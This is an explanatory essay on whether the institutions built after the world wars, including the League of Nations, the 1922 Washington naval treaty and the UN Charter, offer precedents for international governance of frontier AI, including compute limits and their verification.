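# Can the institution-building that followed the Second World War be a model for governing AI?

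## What the comparison claims, and why wars have produced institutions

Between 1944 and 1951 governments built many of the institutions through which states still deal with one another. In July 1944, with the Second World War still under way, delegates of 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries short of foreign currency. In December a conference in Chicago produced a convention on civil aviation. The Charter of the United Nations followed in June 1945, and in 1951 six West European states put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, the European Coal and Steel Community. A large effort in the same years to put atomic energy under international control failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree.

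People who want global rules for artificial intelligence (AI) cite this record as proof that states can agree quickly on hard subjects, while sceptics take it to show that such agreement needs a world war and a dominant victor. Both sides are making the postwar comparison, meaning that they use institution-building after a major war, above all after 1945, as evidence about what can be done for AI. An international institution here means a lasting set of rules agreed by states, usually with an organization to run it.

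### Why AI crosses borders

The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize a contract and work through a problem in chemistry. Companies train these models on vast amounts of data, using data centres full of specialized chips. The chips and data centres are together called compute. A trained model is a file that people can copy, steal or use over the internet from almost anywhere.

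*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out why national rules may fall short. A model that helps chemists find drugs can also help someone find poisons, and one that spots flaws in code can help someone break into the system running it. A country that regulates its own developers strictly can still be harmed by a model that somebody else built or misused. Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects AI to bring geopolitical advantage has a reason to regulate lightly. AI's benefits can also cross borders, but many of the societies with most to gain lack the chips, internet access or trained people needed to use it, and developers may decline to export to countries whose rules are unsuitable or inconsistent.

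Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many more actors will be able to afford a capability in a few years that only a handful of companies can afford today, and an agreement among the present leaders will cover a shrinking share of the actors who have it.

### Three claims in one

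The postwar comparison bundles together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The *possibility claim* is that states can reach far-reaching agreements quickly. One genuine case is enough to establish this and refute the view that diplomacy always takes decades. But the claim is modest, because it leaves open whether the conditions that made speed possible in 1945 exist now.

The *method claim* is that the postwar years show how to reach agreement, for example by drafting early or by settling matters among the great powers before inviting everyone else. One success is weak evidence for this, because failed negotiations may have had the same feature. The atomic energy talks collapsed even though they had expert plans backed by the strongest state in the world. Drawing lessons about method therefore requires comparing successes with failures to see what differed.

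The *template claim* is that a particular postwar body, with its powers and voting rules, is a suitable model for an AI body. This depends on AI being similar to what the postwar body governed. For example, inspectors can weigh uranium, but whether they could measure anything about an AI model as reliably is a technical question that can't be answered by studying diplomatic history.

Most scholarly work on AI institutions is about which existing institutions could serve as templates. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorted them into seven models by function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access. They found 35 existing institutions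 that writers commonly cite as examples, and added 24 that the literature had mostly overlooked. Some of these institutions have nothing to do with a war, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which was founded in 1988 and is the usual example of a body that builds scientific consensus.

The proposal by Ho and colleagues is typical in this respect. It sketches four bodies, with precedents for each. A commission of experts would resemble the climate panel. A standard-setting organization would draw on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a joint safety research project would draw on CERN, the European physics laboratory. For a body that would develop frontier AI and share access to it, the precedents include the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the war but which was never created.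 Three of the four proposals draw on institutions, real or planned, from the two decades after 1944.

Maas and Villalobos are wary of such borrowing. Instead of creating a new institution, states can regulate at home and let the effects spill over, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt organizations they already have. They warn that proposals that draw on bodies "set up decades ago" may underestimate how much global governance has changed since, with states now tending to extend existing institutions. Many of the diplomatic documents that Natorski (2025) analysed in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* go further, presenting AI as the start of an era unlike any before it, to which past solutions no longer apply. Taken literally, that would rule out the postwar comparison. But it would be strange to conclude this before looking at the cases, and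 by mid-2025 the same diplomacy had produced many frameworks but no comprehensive global one.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Claims about how quickly a treaty was made depend on which steps are timed, and there are usually four. First, negotiators settle a text, often at a conference. Second, governments sign it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but is not yet bound by its terms. Third, states ratify the treaty, which means giving their formal consent to be bound, usually after their legislatures have approved. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree, so a minority can block a treaty that the president has signed. Finally, the treaty enters into force and binds the states that have ratified it. The text sets the condition for this, typically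 a certain number of ratifications or ratification by certain states.

The Vienna Convention shows how little we can learn from a single date about how long a treaty took. The UN's International Law Commission took up the subject in 1949. A conference met in 1968 and 1969 and adopted the text. The convention entered into force in 1980, after 35 states had consented. The process could defensibly be said to have taken one year (the conference alone), twenty years (from 1949 to adoption) or thirty-one (from 1949 to entry into force). Someone arguing that diplomacy is fast will naturally prefer the first figure.

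The treaty that states adopted in 1996 to ban all nuclear test explosions has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A condition like this keeps states from being bound while a rival stays free, but it also gives every state on the list a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

States that want to act quickly can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, or they can issue a declaration instead, which needs no ratification and creates no legal obligation. Maas and Villalobos note a trend in US policy towards such nonbinding agreements. A summit declaration that took six months is therefore not evidence that governments move faster now than they did in 1945, when they were ratifying a charter.

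### Why institutions follow wars

Great wars have produced institutions for cooperation even though they leave states poor, exhausted and suspicious of one another. Three explanations for this are especially useful here, and they have different implications for governing AI.

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gives the best-known explanation of why wars have produced institutions in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the end of the Cold War. Victory suddenly gives one state much more power than the others. It can dominate them or withdraw, but Ikenberry focuses on a third course, in which the victor accepts limits on its power in return for lasting consent. The victor has reason to do this because its advantage will fade. Rules that suit it, agreed while it is strong, may continue to favour it after its lead has shrunk, and they take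 less effort than constant coercion. Weaker states also gain, because they fear that the victor will bully or abandon them, and an institution that binds it protects them against both.

A state strong enough to write the rules can also break them, so its promises of restraint are hard to believe. Ikenberry argues that institutions help when a state would lose a lot by leaving them, and that democracies are more believable partners because outsiders can watch their politics and lobby inside them. He finds the bargain at its fullest in 1945, when the United States was a democracy and far more powerful than other states. A rival reading is that fear of the Soviet Union would have held the Western states together whether or not Washington restrained itself. This fits the European bodies of the 1950s reasonably well but fits 1944 badly, because the Soviet Union was then still an ally and had a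 delegation at Bretton Woods.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) leaves much less room for consent. Gilpin argues that the strongest states write international rules to suit themselves. Economies and armies then grow at different rates, until the rules no longer match the distribution of power. Historically, this mismatch has ended in a war among the great powers. On this view, institutions come after wars because only war has settled who is strongest and can therefore make the next set of rules. States may then bargain over details, but the order rests on the outcome of the war.

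A critical juncture, a term from the study of political institutions, is a short period in which the usual constraints loosen and choices have lasting effects. The idea isn't specific to war, but war has these effects to an unusual degree because it discredits or destroys old arrangements, gives governments powers they would never get in peacetime, and concentrates attention. A depression or a disaster might in principle do the same. If historians identify critical junctures only where something important changed, the claim that junctures produce change is circular. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), avoid this by defining a juncture through the choices open to people at the time, so that a period in which change was possible but didn't happen also counts. By that standard, the failure over atomic energy belongs in the record as much as the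 founding of the United Nations.

These accounts can all be partly right about 1945, which combined a dominant power, a decisive victory and a collapse of old constraints. But they have different implications for AI. If Gilpin is right, we should not expect agreed rules while the United States and China are still contesting the lead. Ikenberry's account allows for such rules without a war, provided that some state is far enough ahead to offer restraint that others want, and that they believe the offer. If the loosening of constraints is what matters, supporters of AI governance would need to watch for an opening and have a plan ready.

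### What the counts show

The fullest year-by-year figures for judging how strong the pattern is beyond famous cases come from the Union of International Associations' *Foundation dates of international organizations by type* (2011). The Union has catalogued international organizations since before the First World War. Its intergovernmental entries include multilateral treaties, which it classes as "organizational substitutes", so totals are worth calculating both with and without them.

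| Years | All intergovernmental entries | Without organizational substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–13 | 88 | 18 |
| 1914–18 | 14 | 6 |
| 1919–23 | 117 | 31 |
| 1935–39 | 118 | 23 |
| 1940–44 | 54 | 26 |
| 1945–49 | 263 | 150 |
| 1950–54 | 246 | 114 |

Compared with the five years before each war, total entries rose by about a third after the First World War and slightly more than doubled after the Second. The increases are much larger when measured against the war years, about eightfold after 1918 and nearly fivefold after 1944, but those years are a poor baseline because governments at war with each other sign few treaties. The difference between the two wars is greater without the substitutes, with foundings rising from 18 before the first war to 31 after it, and from 23 before the second to 150 after it. The statistical case that wars produce institutions therefore depends heavily on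 the Second World War.

Foundings of intergovernmental organizations barely fell in the early 1950s and then rose. The Union of International Associations lists 317 intergovernmental entries for the 1940s and 1,219 for the 1970s, a decade that followed no great-power war. By then decolonization had created many new states, and existing organizations were setting up their own offshoots. International organizations can evidently form without a war, but these counts give a small technical bureau the same weight as the United Nations, and large, general bodies may still require one.

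By 2010 the Union classed 75 of the 150 bodies founded in 1945–49 as dead, inactive or unconfirmed, and another 44 as dependent on some other organization. Wars also end institutions, and 29 per cent of the intergovernmental organizations that existed during the 1940s ceased to exist in that decade. Some postwar institutions replaced earlier ones, as when the United Nations took over from the League of Nations.

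The statistical study of the subject goes back to *Intergovernmental Organization and the Preservation of Peace, 1816–1964* (Singer and Wallace, 1970), which compared measures of intergovernmental organization with measures of war between states, leaving out colonial and civil wars. Singer and Wallace acknowledged that, with only two sets of variables, some other factor might explain any correlation. A critical reply, *Intergovernmental Organization and the Preservation of Peace: A Comment on the Abuse of Methodology* (Bleicher, 1971), quotes them as writing, "We have no illusion that we are discovering the causal connections".

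The data also make timing hard to establish. Wallace and Singer's data grew into Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, which many scholars now use, but which has observations only every five years up to 1965. An observation for 1945 cannot by itself separate what governments agreed in the middle of the war from what they agreed after winning it. That difference matters here because, if the planning and much of the bargaining came before victory, the institutions were founded when peace came but their causes were earlier. Similarly, the International Labour Organization dates from 1919, but its basis, according to *International Organisations and Congresses*, lay in earlier activities.

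### Five questions for each case

Counts show a loose association but little about cause. Case histories can show more about cause because they record who wanted what and the order in which things happened, but only if we ask the same questions of each case. Otherwise it is too easy to remember preparation when an effort succeeded and rivalry when it failed. Five questions follow from the explanations above.

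1. *What had people prepared beforehand?* If openings are short, those who arrive with a draft have an advantage. Maas and Villalobos report an objection along these lines to copying the climate panel for AI: almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before it.

2. *Who held power?* Gilpin and Ikenberry both expect a dominant power, a state strong enough to offer large benefits for joining and to impose costs for staying out. A success without one would count against them.

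3. *What did each party gain?* Consent has a price, and the weaker parties' share of the bargain is easy to overlook. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggest tentatively that access to frontier systems could be an incentive to join.

4. *How did the parties check compliance?* Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, matters little where cheating brings no advantage and a great deal where it could be decisive. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring of AI across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

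5. *How long did each step take?* The answer needs separate times for preparation, negotiation, ratification and entry into force. It also needs the time until the institution did the job its founders gave it, which in some of the postwar cases came years after the treaty was in force.

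## After the First World War: the League of Nations and the naval treaty of 1922

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, the first permanent organization meant to prevent war among states in general. Within twenty years, Britain and France were at war with Germany again. But in the winter of 1921–22, five of the same governments agreed to limit their battleships, and those limits held until the end of 1936. Both efforts followed the same war and relied heavily on American proposals, so something else must explain their different outcomes.

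### Writing the Covenant

Governments and private groups did much of the planning for the League during the war. In the United States, a League to Enforce Peace, led by the former president William Howard Taft, had campaigned since 1915, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*. British and French committees reported in 1918, and that December the South African general Jan Smuts published his own plan. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* traces President Woodrow Wilson's draft for the Paris peace talks to the British report and to the proposals of Smuts and the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil.

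The negotiators moved fast because so much had already been written. President Wilson began chairing the drafting commission on 3 February 1919, and after ten meetings it had a first draft of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, on 14 February. The commission then heard the views of thirteen neutral states, and the peace conference adopted a revised text on 28 April. UN Geneva's *Chronology* (2022) dates the signing to 28 June and entry into force to 10 January 1920, less than a year after the commission began work. It helped that the Covenant was the first part of the peace treaty with Germany, because a victor that wanted the treaty had to accept the League too.

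The first draft gave five great powers permanent seats on the League's executive Council and left two seats for all other states. After the smaller states objected, the commission raised the two to four. Japan asked for a clause endorsing the equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals. Britain and the United States opposed it, and it failed despite support from France, Italy and China. France wanted international inspection of armaments and a permanent staff to prepare joint military action. The other powers refused both, and members promised only to exchange "full and frank information" about their forces.

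### The promise of collective action

Under Article 10 of the Covenant, members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. States in a serious dispute had to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the Council, and could not go to war until three months after the ruling or the Council's report. If all the Council members other than the disputants agreed on a report, nobody could go to war with a party that followed it. Under Article 16, a state that went to war in breach of these rules on disputes was deemed to have committed an act of war against every other member, and they all promised to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. The Council could recommend how many troops each government should contribute, but it could not order any government to send them.

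If the Council split over a dispute, members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary. The French delegate Léon Bourgeois complained that with this provision "the whole idea of obligation now disappeared" and that states would need separate alliances. Under a rule Cecil had suggested, most other decisions required the agreement of every member present, so any one of them could veto a decision.

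Members soon had second thoughts even about their promise to impose economic sanctions. In October 1921 the Assembly, where each state had one vote, proposed amendments that would have let the Council allow particular members to delay imposing sanctions, to spare them losses. According to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, these amendments were still awaiting ratification years later.

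### Seven votes short

The US Senate never consented to the Covenant. About a dozen senators opposed any League, but Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, had earlier supported the idea of one. Lodge objected mainly to Article 10, which he thought could draw the country into wars it had not chosen. He proposed fourteen reservations, one of which confirmed that only Congress could declare war. Britain and France indicated that they would accept his terms, but President Wilson would not. In November 1919 the treaty with Lodge's reservations failed by 39 votes to 55, because Wilson's supporters joined the outright opponents in voting against it, and the treaty without them failed by a similar margin. In March 1920 some Democrats defied Wilson, and the version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

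Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* rejects the common popular explanation that isolationism kept the United States out of the League. The votes support this, since most senators voted at one time or another for some form of membership. The refusal is evidence against the view that a dominant power is enough to found an institution. The United States had the strongest economy in the world in 1919, its president had largely designed the League, and its allies were willing to accept weaker American commitments. It still stayed out, because the president and a third of the Senate could each block ratification and neither would give way.

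### Manchuria and Abyssinia

The League settled some disputes between smaller states in its early years, including one between Sweden and Finland and another between Greece and Bulgaria. According to UN Geneva, 63 states were members at one time or another, but the great powers never all took part at the same time. Germany joined in 1926 and gave notice of withdrawal in 1933. By the time the Soviet Union joined in 1934, Japan was also withdrawing.

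Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. Japan used its own veto to block the Council's early appeals for withdrawal. The Council then sent a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton, which signed its report a year after the attack. In February 1933, seventeen months after the fighting began, the Assembly found against Japan. Japan cast the only vote against the resolution, and under the Covenant that vote did not count. By then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria. The League's members agreed not to recognize it but imposed no sanctions. A month later, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

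The League moved much faster against Italy. Italian forces invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935, and four days later the Council members found that Italy had broken the Covenant. Most League members then restricted trade with Italy and lending to it. But they left out oil, which the Italian army could hardly do without, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The British and French governments still hoped to have Mussolini on their side against Germany. Italy annexed the country in May 1936, and the members lifted the sanctions in July.

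The unanimity rule delayed action over Manchuria, but it cannot explain the failure over Abyssinia, where the League reached its verdict in less than a week. In both cases enforcement depended on states accepting losses, and perhaps risking a war, to defend a country in which they had little at stake. American membership would have helped with an oil embargo, because members feared that Italy would simply buy from American suppliers, but it would not have made Britain close the canal.

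Some of the League's less political work lasted much longer. The peace treaty had also created the International Labour Organization, now a United Nations agency, which drafts conventions on working conditions for each state to ratify as it chooses. The United States joined it in 1934 through a joint resolution of Congress, which needs only a simple majority. Five months later the Senate voted 52 to 36 in favour of joining the League's court, again seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The planners of 1941 to 1945 gave enforcement to a new body dominated by the largest powers, but they kept the labour organization and replaced the court with one that had a very similar statute.

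### Five navies agree to stop

When the war ended, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning larger battleships, at great expense and with one another in mind. Senator William Borah led a campaign in Congress for talks, and in 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, invited the main naval powers to Washington.

Hughes opened the conference in November with a list of ships to scrap. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), drawing on a 1968 study, reports that he offered to give up 30 American ships totaling 846,000 tons, half of them still under construction. In return, Britain would scrap 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. The United States, the world's strongest industrial power, was therefore offering the largest cut, and the others knew it could outbuild them if they refused. This comes close to the bargain Ikenberry describes, in which a leading state offers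 restraint while its lead is still worth something to others.

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It covered capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers, and Article V limited any new one to 35,000 tons. The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, gives the following totals for each fleet once new ships had replaced the old ones.

| Power | Limit in tons | Ships of maximum size | Ratio |
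|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 1.67 |

Dividing each limit by 105,000 tons gives the 5:5:3 ratio, and dividing it by 35,000 tons gives the number of full-sized battleships the limit would allow. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) puts the French and Italian share at 1.75, which matches the limits only if the larger ones are rounded to 500,000 and 300,000 tons.

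Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and accepted 60. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also got a ban on new fortifications at many American and British bases in the western Pacific, which would make it harder for either fleet to fight near Japan. The last obstacle was the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship on Hughes's list. Under the compromise, Japan kept the ship, the United States finished two of its own, and Britain could build two more, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

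The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1. Hughes had put Lodge and the leading Democrat in the Senate on the American delegation, so this time the men who would have to win the votes had helped to negotiate the text. It probably also helped that the treaty saved money and committed nobody to defend another country, which made it far easier to support than Article 10. The treaty entered into force in August 1923, eighteen months after it was signed.

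### Why the limits held, and where competition went

The treaty created no inspectorate. It named the ships that each navy could keep and those it had to scrap, and it required governments to notify one another when they began building a replacement. A battleship took about three years to build, in one of a small number of large shipyards, and legislatures debated the cost, so naval attachés could see most of what they needed to. No navy could hide an extra battleship for long. Weight was harder to judge from the quayside than numbers, and Italy later built heavy cruisers well over their permitted tonnage.

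Enforcement was also simple. If one power cheated, the others could resume building, and they had a strong reason to because the extra ships threatened them directly. The League had no comparable way to enforce its rules when Italy invaded Abyssinia. But because the treaty's enforcement relied on direct threats to the signatories, it did not protect other countries, and Japan was within its battleship limits when it invaded Manchuria.

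The powers shifted their competition to what the treaty did not limit. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry eight-inch guns, but a navy could have any number of them. The powers were soon building cruisers up to the size limit, and a conference in Geneva failed to stop them in 1927. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five powers extended the pause in battleship construction to the end of 1936. The 1922 treaty also did not count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun building one in 1929.

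Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and after the invasion of Manchuria they were dominant in Tokyo. Japan now demanded equality, and the United States and Britain refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed. The following year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The historian Stephen Pelz, whom the U.S. Naval Institute cites, dates the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the breakdown of talks in 1936.

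The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* calls the settlement a truce, which seems fair. It lasted almost fifteen years from signature, longer than the League's political authority, and navies scrapped ships they had already paid for. Tight budgets might have slowed construction anyway, so the drop in battleship building can't all be credited to the treaty.

### From tonnage to compute

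Some proposals to limit AI cite the naval treaty directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, until someone can build it safely. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used. The paper cites the scrapping of battleships as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, and the naval inventories as a precedent for registers of AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the naval treaty relevant because it put numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist.

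The comparison works best for the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 leading chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Their draft agreement still requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 such chips, because a higher threshold would tempt developers to spread their work over many small sites, repeating the cruiser problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, covers specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break the rules.

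A harder problem is that training compute is a much less stable measure of a model's capability than tonnage was of a battleship's power. Battleships improved between 1922 and 1936, but tonnage remained a tolerable guide, and the treaty provided for a conference on technical change after eight years. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap through better data and algorithms. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in compute cost every two years. If that fall came mostly from better methods, a model that needed ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the cap in about two years. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, and let the head of a technical body lower the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. Both measures may be necessary, but research can't be counted as ships can, and the naval treaty offers no precedent for controlling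 it.

Checking compliance can also reveal more than it did in 1922. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), point out that the transparency needed to reassure a rival may expose weaknesses the rival can exploit. Foreign admirals learned little new from a list of battleships. Scher and colleagues propose that developers hand over their training code and open their data to inspectors for any training run above 10²² operations, which would reveal far more sensitive information.

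The naval treaty saved money for the governments that signed it, because they owned the battleships and wanted to stop paying for them. Most compute, however, belongs to private companies that expect to profit from it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, around 2 per cent of US national income. A limit on compute would put much of this investment at risk, and the investors would lobby against it.

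If no outsider could catch up with the signatories of an AI agreement, Finke would omit a withdrawal clause, partly because the naval treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty did let any party leave after a fixed term, and Japan left as soon as it could. The other parties were protected because leaving required two years' notice and a battleship took about three years to build. If outsiders could catch up, Finke recommends four months' notice, and reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far also took around four months.

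## The United Nations Charter, 1941 to 1945

Delegates of fifty countries signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, after a two-month conference. The conference started from a draft that the American, British, Soviet and Chinese governments had already negotiated, and American officials had been working towards that draft since early 1942. The Charter therefore took more than three years to produce, although it is probably the best-known evidence that states can build a world organization quickly. Unlike the League, which came out of a peace conference, the UN came out of a working alliance, while the war was still going on in the Pacific.

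### Planning during the war

The US State Department assembled its first planning committee, with fifteen members, at the start of 1940. One member, Adolf Berle, thought American participation in anything like the League "probably impossible". The committee disbanded after Germany overran western Europe that spring. *Instrumental Internationalism* (Wertheim, 2019) uses the planners' minutes to show that for most of 1941 the experts advising the department expected the United States and Britain to police the world together, without any general organization.

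President Franklin Roosevelt held the same view in August 1941, when he met Winston Churchill off Newfoundland to issue the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of aims for the peace. Churchill wanted it to mention an "effective international organization". Roosevelt struck the phrase out, and the published text referred only to a "wider and permanent system of general security". The later organization took its name from the Declaration by United Nations of 1 January 1942, but the declaration's signatories were joining a military alliance against Germany, Italy and Japan.

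According to Wertheim, the planners changed their minds mainly because they feared that American voters would see joint policing with the British Empire as imperialism and might then reject any large role abroad. A new State Department committee under Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, met on 12 February 1942. By 7 March its leading members were assuming there would be a world organization, and on 28 March they sketched something close to the Security Council. The great powers would make the decisions, and a few smaller states would sit with them in rotation but without a veto. Welles called the rotating seats "a sop for the smaller states". Roosevelt agreed to a world organization only in early 1943, after Welles showed him that the great powers could keep control inside a universal body.

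The planners also wanted the organization in place before the fighting stopped, because they believed the war had created a critical juncture that would end when peace came. Welles warned that postponement "might give American opinion time to veer away" from international commitments.

### From Dumbarton Oaks to Yalta

In October 1943 the four powers declared in Moscow that they would set up a general organization open to all "peace-loving states". James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, traces the Security Council's voting rule from that declaration. American, British and Soviet officials negotiated at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from 21 August to 28 September 1944. Chinese officials then replaced the Soviet delegation for nine days, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not negotiate with Japan's enemy. The published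 proposals included an assembly of all members, a Security Council responsible for keeping the peace, and a court. They did not include a voting rule for the Council, and noted that the question was still under consideration.

All four governments wanted the permanent members of the Council to have a veto. They disagreed about whether a permanent member could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union insisted that it could, and the other three said it should have to abstain. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, since their country would be the only Communist state among the permanent members and the League had expelled it for attacking Finland. But Roosevelt had doubts about the American position too. In January 1945 he worried that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico without an American vote.

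Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. A party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council voted on a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member could veto sanctions or force even if it was the accused.

The Charter gave the Council powers that the League's had lacked, because members promised to carry out its decisions and supply it with armed forces. Under the Charter's central bargain, the strongest states would join and bear most of the burden of enforcement, and in return the veto assured each of them that the others would never use the Council against it. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat. It changed course partly because a veto might stop the Council "meddling unduly", as one French diplomat put it, in French affairs, which then included a large empire. James concludes that the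 UN could not have existed without American, Soviet and British vetoes. China and France owed their vetoes largely to American and British sponsorship.

### How the voting rule works

The original United Nations Charter (1945) gave the Council eleven members, five of them permanent and six elected for two-year terms. Every decision needed seven votes. On procedural matters any seven would do. On all other matters the seven had to include the permanent members, apart from any that had to abstain as a party to the dispute. (Since 1965 the Council has had fifteen members and has needed nine votes.)

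Suppose a small country accuses the Soviet Union of invading it, and the ten other members of the Security Council take the small country's side.

| Proposal | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put the complaint on the agenda | 10 to 1 | Passes, because any seven votes are enough on procedure |
| Recommend terms of settlement | 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union abstaining | Passes, because a party to the dispute may not vote |
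| Order sanctions | 10 to 1 | Fails, because the one vote against is a permanent member's |

If the invader had no permanent seat, the Security Council could impose sanctions by seven votes to four, provided that all five permanent members voted in favor. They also needed votes from two of the six elected members, so any five elected members could block sanctions by voting against them.

The Charter gave fewer states a veto than the League's unanimity rule had, but each veto was more valuable because the Council could now order states to act. Wertheim notes that the planners gave up on defining aggression and dropped the League's automatic sanctions, leaving the great powers to decide case by case what threatened the peace. The Charter created no inspectors, but an invasion is easy to detect. The hard part of enforcement was always going to be getting the permanent members to agree on whether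 an act threatened the peace.

### The smaller states at San Francisco

The conference opened on 25 April 1945, and the smaller states arrived with hundreds of amendments. Herbert Evatt, who led Australia's campaign against the veto, accepted a veto over military action because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". One Australian proposal would have required the votes of three permanent members to veto a motion.

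Few people outside the great powers knew exactly what the leaders had agreed at Yalta. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a secret cable to the Australian government, reported that New Zealand had asked for an explanation on 17 May and that only Britain had answered. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, gave his personal opinion that the veto would not block inquiries into a dispute. On 22 May the smaller states submitted 23 written questions, which exposed a split among the great powers. In a second cable, on 4 June, Forde and Evatt reported that the Soviet Union thought the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute.

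Harry Hopkins, an American envoy who was in Moscow to talk about Poland, raised the problem with Stalin on 6 June. Stalin overruled Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and called it "an insignificant matter". Edward Stettinius, the American secretary of state, believed the conference would otherwise have failed. James suggests that Stalin could afford the concession after getting his way over the government of Poland.

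The great powers then answered the 23 questions in a joint statement, which the United Nations' *Article 27* reprints. No single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But despite what Cadogan had said, a permanent member could veto an investigation, because an investigation might begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. If members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the veto would apply to that decision too. A permanent member could use one veto to have a proposal classed as non-procedural and a second to defeat it.

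Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft. The committee approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Evatt also fought over the procedure for amending the Charter, and minutes published by the U.S. State Department record Stettinius planning a talk about "how to handle Mr. Evatt and the Filipinos". The great powers won that argument too, so an amendment can take effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

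The smaller states did secure free discussion in the Council. Before the Council calls on a state that isn't a Council member for troops, it must also let that state take part in decisions about their use. The smaller states also had the General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can discuss anything within the Charter's scope, and it can make recommendations on anything except a dispute that the Council is already handling. The UN's recent bodies on AI come from the Assembly, not the Council.

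### Winning over the Senate

Roosevelt had campaigned for the League as the Democratic candidate for vice president in 1920, and lost. This time the administration involved Congress early. Both chambers passed resolutions supporting a postwar organization in the autumn of 1943, before the allies had a text. Officials briefed congressional leaders in private, and Roosevelt put senior members of both parties on the delegation to San Francisco, including Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican senator. Hughes had taken the same precaution with the naval treaty of 1922.

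The State Department also campaigned for public support. It set up its first public affairs office and distributed 2.1 million publications through more than four hundred citizen groups, including unions, churches and women's organizations (Haynes and Ignatieff, *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*). Working through these groups made the department look less as if it was lobbying Congress. John Dickey, who ran the office, wanted to start as soon as the Dumbarton Oaks proposals were out. He argued that once there was a finished treaty, the only question left would be "Are you for or against this treaty now?" The delegation then took 42 consultants to San Francisco, including the head of the Church Peace Union, who left an account in *First-hand Report from the San Francisco Conference* (Atkinson 1970).

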